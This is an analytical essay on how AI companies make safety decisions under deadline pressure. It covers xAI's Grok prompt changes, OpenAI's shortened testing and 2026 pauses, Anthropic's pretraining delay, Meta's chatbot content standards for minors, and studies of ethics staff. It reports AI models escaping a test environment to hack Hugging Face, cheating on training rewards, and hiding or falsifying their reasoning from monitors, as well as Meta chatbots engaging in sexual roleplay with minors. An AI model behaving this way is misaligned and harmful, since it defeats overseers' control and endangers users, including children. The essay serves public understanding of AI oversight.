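At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody altered the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts. Gizmodo quoted xAI's explanation that the new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. xAI called the change unauthorized and a violation of its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had a review process for prompt changes but told users that somebody had circumvented it. xAI didn't identify the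 person or explain how they had done it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had already blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February.

After the May incident, xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and to monitor Grok's answers constantly. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub.

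In early July, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. xAI removed the instruction but later blamed a different change, a software update on the night of July 7 that it said had accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt for about 16 hours. One was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, much like the instruction Pliny claimed to have found in ChatGPT.

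This time xAI did not report that anyone had bypassed a review. If its explanation is right, the checks it had promised in May either did not cover the software that assembled the prompt or failed to catch the old instructions. Publishing the prompt let outsiders find the line about political correctness, but they could not see text that other software added later. xAI deleted the outdated code, restructured the system around it and published a new prompt.

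## Release dates: testing cut short, and releases held back

OpenAI launched the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 even though some of its testers had doubts about it. A release date can also weaken a safety test at an earlier stage, because testers may run out of time before they find anything to report. IBM's agent developers mentioned time pressure only in general terms, but journalists have described it in more detail at OpenAI, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed releases for safety reasons, most clearly in the second half of 2026.

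### What a short test can miss

A deadline affects some tests more than others. A model will get much the same score on 1,000 fixed questions whether staff have a week or six months to run them, provided they have enough computing power. Red teaming is a search, so testers with less time are more likely to miss a flaw. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of finding a serious weak point in a model's protections on any working day. The team would miss it 77% of the time in one working week, 34% of the time in a month, and almost never in six months. These numbers are invented, and real testers learn as they go.

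A deadline also limits what a company can do about a bad test result. Engineers can retrain the model or build a new safeguard if they have two months left, but with two days left, executives can only postpone the launch, release something else or accept the risk.

### GPT-4o in one week

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its risk tests of GPT-4o, which it had launched in May. The story relies mainly on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

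The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then in its first version. Staff rated a model's risks as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI could release it only if the rating was medium or lower once protections were in place, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). The rule set no minimum time for determining the rating. Testers did the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees, and the preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results.

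A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a more favorable account. In April, seeing that time would be tight, this person talked to company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback was sensible because a bad result could change what OpenAI released without delaying the launch, but it could help only if a week of testing was long enough to find the problem.

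The team member said the week had been enough, though "squeezed", and that the team agreed afterward not to do it that way again. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in the future. Held also said that OpenAI had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* supports part of this. It reports that more than 100 outside red teamers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June, starting well before the launch and finishing well after it.

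Both sides therefore agree that the testing took a week, but disagree about whether that was enough. The employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they complained that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

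### From months to days

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to an April 11 summary by Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Staff and other groups that assess OpenAI's models had recently received only days for their evaluations. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) noted that the company used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quoted a current tester who used the word "reckless".

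The first version of the Preparedness Framework was still in force, though OpenAI replaced it a few days later. The reports linked the shorter schedule to competition from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. As in 2024, OpenAI's leadership had the authority to set a later date. When a reporter asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the updated framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and a company that releases smaller improvements more often can reasonably spend less time testing each one. Automated tests have also replaced some slow manual work. But according to City AM's summary, some researchers believed OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. This complaint is more serious, and the points above don't address it. If the researchers were right,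 OpenAI had cut the content of the tests as well as the time spent on them.

Longer testing would not have fixed every problem. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update, two weeks after the report, it was not testing for sycophancy, so more time would not have produced a score for it.

### The emails of 2026

The evidence for the 2026 account is stronger because reporters saw the messages. In September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a shortened reprint of the Times report, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

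In July 2026, months after the emails, two of OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack*, 2026). The timing makes the executives' reply look bad, but it doesn't show that the deadline caused the incident or that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented it.

The two employees worried that the tests themselves could be dangerous, whereas the concern in 2024 and 2025 had been that testers might miss a danger that would later reach the public. OpenAI's formal process was less suited to handling danger during testing. The second version of the Preparedness Framework, then in force, required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not classify any model as Critical until September 1, 2026. Below that threshold,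 executives had wide discretion over how closely to monitor a test.

Business Standard's version of the story identifies the executives only by seniority and includes no reply from OpenAI, though the company had already acknowledged gaps in its monitoring after the July incident.

OpenAI did respond a few days later to a similar criticism from David Robinson, who had helped write the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. Robinson resigned and wrote in the Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take enough care, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge, and argued for precautions closer to those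 in aviation and nuclear power. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson is a critic who had just left, but few people were better placed to compare the written procedure with how it was used across many launches. The spokesperson's answer was also accurate, because OpenAI had done both by then.

### OpenAI slows down

Sam Altman said the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported on August 7, in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, that the company was also pausing some work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

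OpenAI gave more details on August 18. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), it said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" so that monitoring, alignment and security could catch up with its models. OpenAI cited both the July incident and Astra. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

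During the pause, OpenAI built much of what its two employees seem to have wanted. Automated monitors now check models' reasoning and use of tools, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out malicious behavior within another 30 minutes, they must pause the work. Deutscher reported that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Executives in a hurry might have resisted it for that reason. OpenAI also narrowed some access permissions and removed several internal applications.

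The delay also had a commercial cost. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed Altman's comment that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI had strong reasons to hurry at the time. 刘 cited reports that its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and that some investors were disappointed with its growth compared with Anthropic's.

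None of these accounts names the person who ordered the August pause, though Altman, whose position gives him the final say over releases, defended it publicly. The framework's threshold helped prompt the pause. But the emails had given executives a reason to strengthen monitoring months earlier, and the executives reportedly kept to the schedule until the company faced a public incident and a possible Critical rating.

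OpenAI paused training again in September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. The company canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the same month.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has more often presented its caution as a choice made in advance. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had not established that Opus 4 could substantially help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore launched the model with added protections against such misuse and against theft of the model's weights, instead of holding back the release. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive and a designated Responsible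 Scaling Officer had the final say on whether a model needed the stricter safeguards.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

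Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

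The decision came from the top of the company, as OpenAI's did, but it came before pretraining. At that stage, there is no finished model for customers to ask about and no launch party to cancel. Engineers also still have time to change how they will train the model, which they could not have done in the week before GPT-4o's release. Amodei's claim that Anthropic acted without an incident is plausible, though the company had disclosed autonomous hacks by its own models that summer, as ABC News noted in August.

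Amodei argues that such choices can pressure competitors to match them. Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It depends on the practice attracting enough employees and customers to make up for the lost time, and Amodei acknowledges that competition also pushes companies away from such practices.

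### Whether outsiders can check a pause

People outside a company cannot easily distinguish a pause for safety from an ordinary gap between training runs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and be using the time and computing power for the next stage. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company misrepresented such a public promise. The Yicai article reported similar doubts about OpenAI, including the suggestion that laboratories could cite safety to hide that a training run had gone badly.

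These are suspicions, and there is no evidence of deception. OpenAI's August pause at least followed an incident that Hugging Face had disclosed independently, and OpenAI committed to specific new monitoring. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and these evaluators may eventually be able to confirm such claims.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step in a September interview with Fortune (2026), but wanted pacing to be "predictable" and "verifiable" across the leading companies. An executive can reverse their own decision to pause, and competitors can keep working in the meantime. Adler also said companies should use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

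### How much time a delay buys

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other companies keep working and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group says the essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough.

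The 14-day wait might have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a wait of this length would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by about 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the shortest that Amodei has proposed for the industry. Both delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Neither is closely comparable to the two to three days, which concern a different milestone.

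All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up AI research. They also measure how long a dangerous capability is postponed, which is not the main benefit Anthropic claims for its delay. If its engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the next model could be considerably safer even if the field is delayed by only three days.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland's group believes making the risks that small would take many years of slower development. Because the US lead over China is far shorter than that, the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If the group is right, a company can't solve the problem by delaying its own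 releases.

### Models that employees do not want released

Some people inside the companies now doubt that delaying a release would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report, cites more than two dozen sources who described debates at the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Some insiders think researchers can still solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

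The sources gave technical reasons for their concern. They said more capable models have become better at earning rewards in training by cheating, and the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or shown the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. If so, testing for longer may not help, because a model that behaves well only while people are watching could pass a long test as easily as a short one.

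Researchers and employees also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. These sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common their views are at companies with thousands of employees. Executives have publicly expressed some of the same worries about speed, so the dispute is partly about whether executives will act on those worries.

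An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the delay in pretraining and said the company might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us".

One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and give outsiders only limited access through particular products. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but employees would still test the models and use them in research. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and one of the two models in the July incident had never been released.

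## Written rules and executive decisions: Meta's chatbots and minors

In most of the cases so far, a harmful choice either escaped formal review or reached reviewers who had too little time or influence. The case of Meta's chatbots suggests that more review may not be enough to solve the problem. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, staff from several departments had approved detailed written rules for the chatbots' replies, and those rules allowed romantic conversations with children.

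### Rules made of examples

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's generative AI products, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' reprint of the Reuters story. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was authentic.

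The standards paired sample requests with acceptable and unacceptable responses. The chatbot could deflect a request for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, for instance, with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. If somebody asked for a picture of children fighting, an image of a boy punching a girl was acceptable, but a realistic image of one girl impaling another was not. Some general rules had exceptions. The chatbots could not use hate speech, for example, but they could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than White people.

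The passages on children set similar limits. They permitted romantic or sensual conversation with a child and compliments on a child's attractiveness, and one example marked acceptable involved an eight-year-old. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Whoever wrote these rules seems to have considered the danger to children and decided where it began.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualizing children. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters questioned, and it declined to release the new version of the document. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative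 described the offending passages as hypotheticals, not actual policy.

The passages may have been an error. A lawyer who approves 200 pages may not study every example, and may trust a general ban on sexualizing children to cover the details. But in that case several departments missed a serious mistake in a document meant to prevent such mistakes. Calling the passages hypothetical is also a weak defense, because contractors who judge a chatbot's replies work from hypothetical examples.

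### How an example reaches the model

Reuters did not describe Meta's training process step by step, but developers commonly use such rules to label data. Contractors read conversations and mark each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. No rulebook covers every conversation, so contractors look for the closest example in the rules, and a single bad example can affect thousands of labels. Engineers then use the labels to train the model or a separate filter that blocks unacceptable replies.

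Suppose a 14-year-old starts a romantic scene with a chatbot, which could play along or change the subject. If the rules ban romance with minors, a contractor marks playing along as unacceptable, and training makes such replies rarer. If the rules permit it, both replies pass, and training favors whichever scores higher on another reward signal. Playing along would probably score higher on a signal based on users' ratings.

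Meta's standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" responses, so the people who approved them may have thought of the romantic examples as the outer limit of what Meta would tolerate. Training could still make such replies common.

Testers who judged the finished chatbot by the same standards would also count the romantic reply as a pass. Passi and Barocas described the same problem with faulty prediction targets. In a letter that September, US Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta how staff added examples to the document, who approved them, and whether the company's red teams used it.

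The rules explain only part of the chatbots' behavior, because the chatbots often broke them. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and an expert witness in a lawsuit against Meta, cited internal tests in which the chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure is the worst result, not the average.

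### What employees wrote in early 2024

The lawsuit in which McCoy testified provides the best evidence of how Meta made decisions about chatbots and minors. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed it in December 2023, accusing the company of failing to protect minors on Facebook and Instagram. A few weeks or months later, Meta released its AI companions, chatbots that play characters and keep users company. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that they became part of the case when Torrez won access to Meta's chatbot records at a hearing in November 2025.

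Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes several internal Meta emails and messages from a filing that became public in January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic companions under 18. Sinha did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such companions because "it sexualizes minors."

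In February an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. He agreed with Sinha and Davis on the second point. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to emphasize choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

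In March two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that "we" had "pushed hard" for a way to turn generative AI off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had resisted, "stating Mark decision". According to the exchange, staff were also working on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

Nick Clegg, who headed global policy until early 2025, was also uneasy. In an email, he called Meta's approach to sexualized companions unwise and worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use for them. He asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that and predicted a backlash.

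### What the messages prove

The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to adopt reasonable protections against sexually exploitative conversations with children. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic companions for adults.

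Stone is right about those two limits, if the employee relayed Zuckerberg's views accurately. But a ban on explicit conversations with younger teenagers still permits romantic conversations that aren't explicit, and it may not cover older teenagers. Stone's reply, as Reuters quotes it, also doesn't address parental controls.

The evidence that Zuckerberg rejected parental controls is indirect. An employee reported what the generative AI leaders had said about his decision, and he wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Managers who want to end an argument have a reason to say the chief executive has decided. The messages Reuters quotes give no reason for rejecting the controls, so it is hard to judge whether there was a good one. They show that employees asked for a specific protection and that people with more authority refused it. Whether Zuckerberg or the generative AI leaders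 made the final decision matters more for assigning blame than for understanding what happened.

In January 2026, the week before the filing became public, Meta changed its position and said it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until stronger controls were ready. The employees had asked for a similar protection almost two years earlier. Meta told Engadget that it had announced plans for the controls in October 2025, and that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram.

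Meta's chatbots did not reliably follow even the restrictions that Zuckerberg and the safety staff reportedly agreed on. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's companions included sexualized underage characters and that the chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age. An executive's decision to prohibit something has little effect until staff implement it through labels, filters and tests.

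None of the messages that Reuters quotes mentions the content standards, so it is unclear how the standards relate to the executives' decisions. The reviewers may have decided for themselves that romantic conversations with minors were acceptable. Or they may have been writing down what executives had already decided, since the reported line between romantic and explicit conversation is similar in the messages and the standards. If so, an approval would show only that staff accepted the decision, not that they agreed with it. Clegg, for example, objected to the company's approach, although public policy staff were among those who approved the standards.

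### What the courts decided

On March 24, 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law, according to the Associated Press' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026). The verdict concerned Meta's platforms, not its chatbots in particular. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform they would have avoided if Meta had properly informed them of its risks. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state had asked for about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

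Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second part of the case without a jury. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on August 6, holds that Facebook and Instagram helped create a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. Biedscheid compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment.

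Most of the ruling deals with features such as notifications and the recommendation of children's accounts to adults. Biedscheid made one factual finding on chatbots, based on testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and teenagers can misuse them for sexualized interactions. But he also ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The second order is close to the restriction that Sinha and Davis had wanted in January 2024.

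Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's defense of its chatbots and concluded that the company should have expected teenagers to misuse them. Meta had presented considerable evidence that teenagers try to get around its age checks, yet it expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use the chatbots as intended. Uber's designers made a similar mistake when they left jaywalkers out of their software, even though the company's trainers taught operators to watch for them.

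Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms because he thought doing so would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He raised no such objection to the orders on chatbots. He didn't explain the difference, but when the standards became public, Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, had told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling material is different from one that produces the material itself.

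The state had also asked for an independent child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because the state had not clearly defined what the monitor would measure or which standards would apply. Instead, Meta must report on its compliance twice a year for five years, and the state can return to court if the company falls short. Biedscheid may still appoint a monitor for a particular requirement if it causes frequent disputes.

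*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the safeguards apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta has said it will appeal. KANW (2026) reported that Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years". The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

Meta later faced much larger payments in two cases that did not involve its decisions about chatbots. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over false statements about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Meta has also agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement of a lawsuit over social media harm, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026).

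Biedscheid made no finding on the content standards, on who rejected parental controls, or on whether Zuckerberg overruled the safety staff. One side selected the messages as evidence, and the other still disputes them.

### Software that reviews the risks

Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features across its platforms, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). The article, published by the US broadcaster NPR in May 2025, used internal documents and information from current and former employees. Human reviewers had previously done almost all of these assessments, partly because an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had required privacy reviews since 2012.

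| | Earlier reviews | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risks | Human reviewers, in almost all cases | Usually an AI system, from a questionnaire that the product team fills in |
| What allows a launch | The reviewers' approval | The product team's own check that it has met the system's requirements |
| When humans review a project | By default | In some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the product team wants more feedback |

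The AI system gives most teams an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team has to do about them. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the aim was to simplify decisions and give product teams more responsibility. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues", and was auditing the automated decisions. It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

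There is a reasonable case for the change, because a company that releases many small updates can waste its reviewers' time on routine ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automation could reduce duplicated work and that a company can't be both fast and thorough without it, but that people still have to check the system.

Critics worried about who would now make the judgments. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates their teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more products to launch with less opposition, so Meta would prevent fewer problems before they caused harm. Another former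 employee called the plan almost "self-defeating", because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

The two sides also differ on what counts as low risk. The internal documents show that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety and risks to young people. Many changes in those areas may well be minor, but the system relies on the product team's answers, and a team can't report a danger it hasn't recognized. CarCorp's team, for example, debated its credit score cutoff at length without discussing which borrowers would lose out, so a questionnaire might not have revealed the problem.

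Automation would not have corrected the chatbot rules either. If a system had checked a romantic reply to a minor against the content standards, it would have found an example that permitted the reply. A human reviewer could have objected to the rule, as Sinha and Davis objected to underage companions. But human reviewers had approved the standards, so keeping people in the process does not guarantee that bad rules will be corrected.

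Meta was expanding the automated system through April and May 2025. It planned for its European headquarters in Ireland to keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union, where platforms face stricter rules.

The 2026 trial also provided evidence about the effects of automation elsewhere in Meta. US platforms send reports of suspected child sexual abuse to a national clearinghouse, which passes them on to the police. If nobody at Meta has looked at the material, New Mexico's investigators need a warrant to open it. The commander of the state's unit for such crimes testified that about 75% of Meta's reports required one, a higher share than for any other platform, and that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". The New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse material involving users in the state before sending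 it. The order doesn't cover the risk reviews Meta conducts before launching a product.

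## Ethics and responsible AI staff: what reviewers can change

Meta's safety staff could object to the company's plans for romantic chatbots, but more senior people made the decisions. Three interview studies suggest that most people who review AI products are in a similar position. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021) asked practitioners what helped or hindered their work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023) studied what happens when ethics staff try to get a product changed. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024) traced how companies' ethics programs grow and how much they affect products.

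| | Rakova and colleagues | Ali and colleagues | Ahlawat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 26 people at 19 organizations, 21 of them in the US | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms | 26 people in the US who worked on AI ethics at 8 companies |
| Date | Late 2019 | Published in June 2023 | February to July 2023 |
| Recruitment | Convenience sampling and referrals | Messages to more than 150 people, referrals and LinkedIn's suggestions | LinkedIn searches, personal networks, online groups and referrals |
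| Other evidence | A workshop with 13 small groups | About 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars | None |

Many of the people Ali and colleagues contacted declined, often because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 who agreed would not let the researchers record them. The sample may overrepresent people with a grievance and still leave out those with the most serious stories, who may have been the least free to talk. The three studies also mostly record one side of a disagreement. Ali and colleagues interviewed only four people who worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics, and product managers might remember the same meetings differently.

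### A consultation shortly before launch

The ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues mostly found their coworkers friendly and willing to help. Problems began when following their advice would require extra time or money.

Suppose the electricity company's product team asks an ethics specialist to look at its assistant two weeks before launch. The specialist notices the missing category for customers who depend on medical equipment. To add it, the team would have to relabel old conversations, retrain a model and repeat its tests. Interviewees said that teams often consulted them this late, after training a model but before releasing it, which led to a scramble to fix the problem if that was still feasible. One specialist thought that most of the resulting anger would disappear if teams came earlier, and wondered why they didn't.

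The specialist can recommend the new category but usually can't require it. Product managers control the budget for relabeling data and the staff time for a fairness test. Company leaders set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sam, remembered teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch," but no hostility. Another said that sometimes no vice president would stand up for the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

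Reviewers therefore have to rely on persuasion. Dave, who worked in trust and safety (the staff who deal with abuse and fraud on a platform), tried to identify the most influential person in a product team and have them in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, had to message engineers often enough to get their help but not so often that they resented it. Interviewees put their effort into receptive teams and sometimes gave up on the others. The electricity company might therefore add the category only if the product manager happens to care about it.

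Specialists who keep pressing may risk their careers. Sam said calling loudly for "more brakes" was risky because the normal process had no place for it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Interviewees thought people from marginalized backgrounds faced the greatest pressure, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

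### Metrics and reorganizations

Ali and colleagues identify three barriers, the first of which is the priority given to launches. The second is that companies reward what they can measure. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His team was supposed to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that strong, and because the burden of proof was on the people who wanted a change, the company kept favoring engagement.

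Some ethics staff responded by trying to develop their own metrics. Someone had once advised Dave that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's main measures of success. But an ethics metric can narrow the discussion. When specialists introduced engineers to tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer. Some of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than having none.

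The third barrier is frequent reorganization. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Reorganizations disrupt everyone's work, but especially that of ethics specialists. They have no formal authority, so they rely on personal relationships, and a new product manager has no obligation to help them.

### Decoupling

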